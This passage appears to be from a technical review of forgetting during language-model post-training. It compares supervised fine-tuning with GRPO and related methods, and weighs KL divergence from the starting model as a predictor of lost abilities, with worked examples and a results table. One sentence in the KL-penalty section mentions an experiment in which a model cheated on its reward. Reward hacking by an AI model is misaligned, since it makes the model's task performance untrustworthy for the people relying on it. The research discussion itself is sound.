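Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that a model forgets in proportion to how far it moves from the starting model on the new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, and tried dozens of settings. On unrelated benchmarks, the GRPO models kept more of their earlier abilities than supervised models that did equally well on the new task, even though the GRPO training included no KL penalty.

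The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted the loss for both kinds of training. A curve fitted to the language models explained 71% of the variation in the loss. In a small image network, which the researchers could train to completion many times, KL divergence explained 96%. The size of the change in the network's parameters explained only 34% to 58%.

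The image network had learned to recognise digits and clothing. The researchers then trained it to name any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one, and measured what it forgot about clothing. Suppose that, when shown an even digit, the network answers 4 with a probability of 60%, 8 with 20%, and odd digits with 20%. Reinforcement learning can remove the odd answers and keep 4 and 8 in the same proportion, at 75% and 25%. The distance KL(new ‖ old) is log(1/0.8), or 0.22. Supervised training on labels that are always 8 would also give a perfect score, but the distance would be log(1/0.2), or 1.61.

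Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. Real runs can end further away, as in the theory section's runs where the model was rewarded equally for writing 1 or 2 but ended up writing only one of them.

Their best evidence that distance from the starting model matters more than the algorithm is that a model trained with supervision, on labels chosen to keep that distance as small as possible, forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage also doesn't seem to come from punishing wrong answers. A model trained only to reinforce its own correct answers retained about as much as one trained with GRPO, while a model trained on fixed examples of right and wrong answers forgot about as much as one trained with supervision.

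Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that the protection against forgetting came from training on the model's own current outputs. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on number puzzles, supervised training gained 25.5 points on the puzzles and lost 36.4 on average on other tasks, while GRPO gained 60.4 and lost nothing. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new examples at the start of each pass through the data.

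However, Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found the same inconsistency with methods for teaching models new facts. On one dataset, models that moved further from the starting model forgot more, but on another, distance was often negatively correlated with forgetting how to follow instructions. Each correlation used only six data points, so this is weak evidence against the link, but it does suggest that the link has exceptions.

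A few diverged runs could also produce a strong correlation between distance from the starting model and poor performance, even if distance predicted nothing among the stable runs. A diverged model will usually be far from the starting model and bad at everything. Anyone repeating the analysis should mark the diverged runs on the plot.

The explanation from separate clusters of outputs, described in the theory section, held when Chen and colleagues simulated a policy with two clusters, but not when they simulated one with a single cluster. In that case, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than supervised training, losing 0.70 of the overlap with the old knowledge compared with 0.64. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* proves that the disturbance to old behaviour shrinks exponentially as the clusters move apart, but it assumes a training target that explicitly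 includes the old behaviour, which developers who reward only the new task do not have.

### What a strong penalty protects, and what it costs

If distance goes with forgetting, a stronger KL penalty might seem the obvious remedy. But some tasks can't be learned without moving far. To raise success on a prompt from a fraction p to a fraction q, a model must move by at least

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

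whatever the algorithm. Going from 50% to 90% requires a distance of 0.37, while going from 1% to 90% requires 3.8. With β = 0.5, the penalty for the second improvement would be 1.9, more than twice the 0.89 it adds to the average reward. A penalty that strong lets a model polish skills it has and keeps it from learning ones it lacks. In the experiment on reward hacking, the ordinary penalty likewise stopped the cheating along with most of the improvement in accuracy.

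The penalty can also miss damage outside the training prompts. In the Alice and Bob experiments, a model that always chooses Alice, instead of choosing each character half the time, moves only log 2, or 0.69, from the starting model. With β = 0.04, the penalty for this is less than 0.03, while the reward for a correct answer is 1. Yet making the same choice under the other label reduced accuracy there to zero.

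Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make this objection in general form. They prove a limit on forgetting that uses the KL divergence on the old task's prompts:

loss of average reward ≤ B × √(H/2 × KL per token)

where B is the range of possible rewards and H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of 500 tokens and a KL of 0.0001 per token, the model can lose at most 0.16. With a KL of 0.01, the limit is above 1 and guarantees nothing. A small KL on the new task's prompts guarantees nothing about the old task either, unless the two kinds of prompt are similar.

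The researchers trained models that read both images and text on five tasks in a row, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, first with each task tested right after the model trained on it, and then with all five tested at the end. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that works with the probabilities of whole answers, and CPO is the researchers' own method.

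| Model | Training | Just after each task | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Supervised | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| 4B | GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| 4B | GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| 4B | GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| 4B | CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |
| 2B | GRPO | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 |
| 2B | GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8 | 42.3 | 6.5 |
| 2B | GSPO | 64.7 | 49.9 | 14.8 |
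| 2B | CPO | 65.3 | 53.8 | 11.5 |

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training here too, but it still caused a lot. Luo and colleagues' figures suggest that the ordinary KL penalty reduced both forgetting and learning, although they conclude that it fails to reduce forgetting. The penalty reduced the loss from forgetting by more than 4 points in both models. The larger model learned almost as much with the penalty and finished ahead of where it did without it. The smaller one learned 7 points less and finished behind, and it may have forgotten less partly because it had less to lose.

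They also present the result as a challenge to *RL's Razor*, which they read as crediting the penalty with reducing forgetting. But Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty. They claim that models that happen to stay close to the starting model forget less, which could be true even if forcing a model to stay close works badly.

CPO protects performance on earlier tasks without storing their prompts. After each task, it finds the parameters that changed most during training and penalizes changes to them in later tasks. With CPO, the 4-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of its performance on earlier tasks and learned new ones almost as well as with GSPO. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen parameters gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, about the same as GSPO, so the choice of parameters matters. On eleven outside benchmarks, the original model averaged 59.5%, compared with 50.9% after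 GSPO and 64.3% after CPO. CPO worked less well in the 2-billion-parameter model, which still lost 11.5 points across the five tasks, about as much as with plain GRPO.
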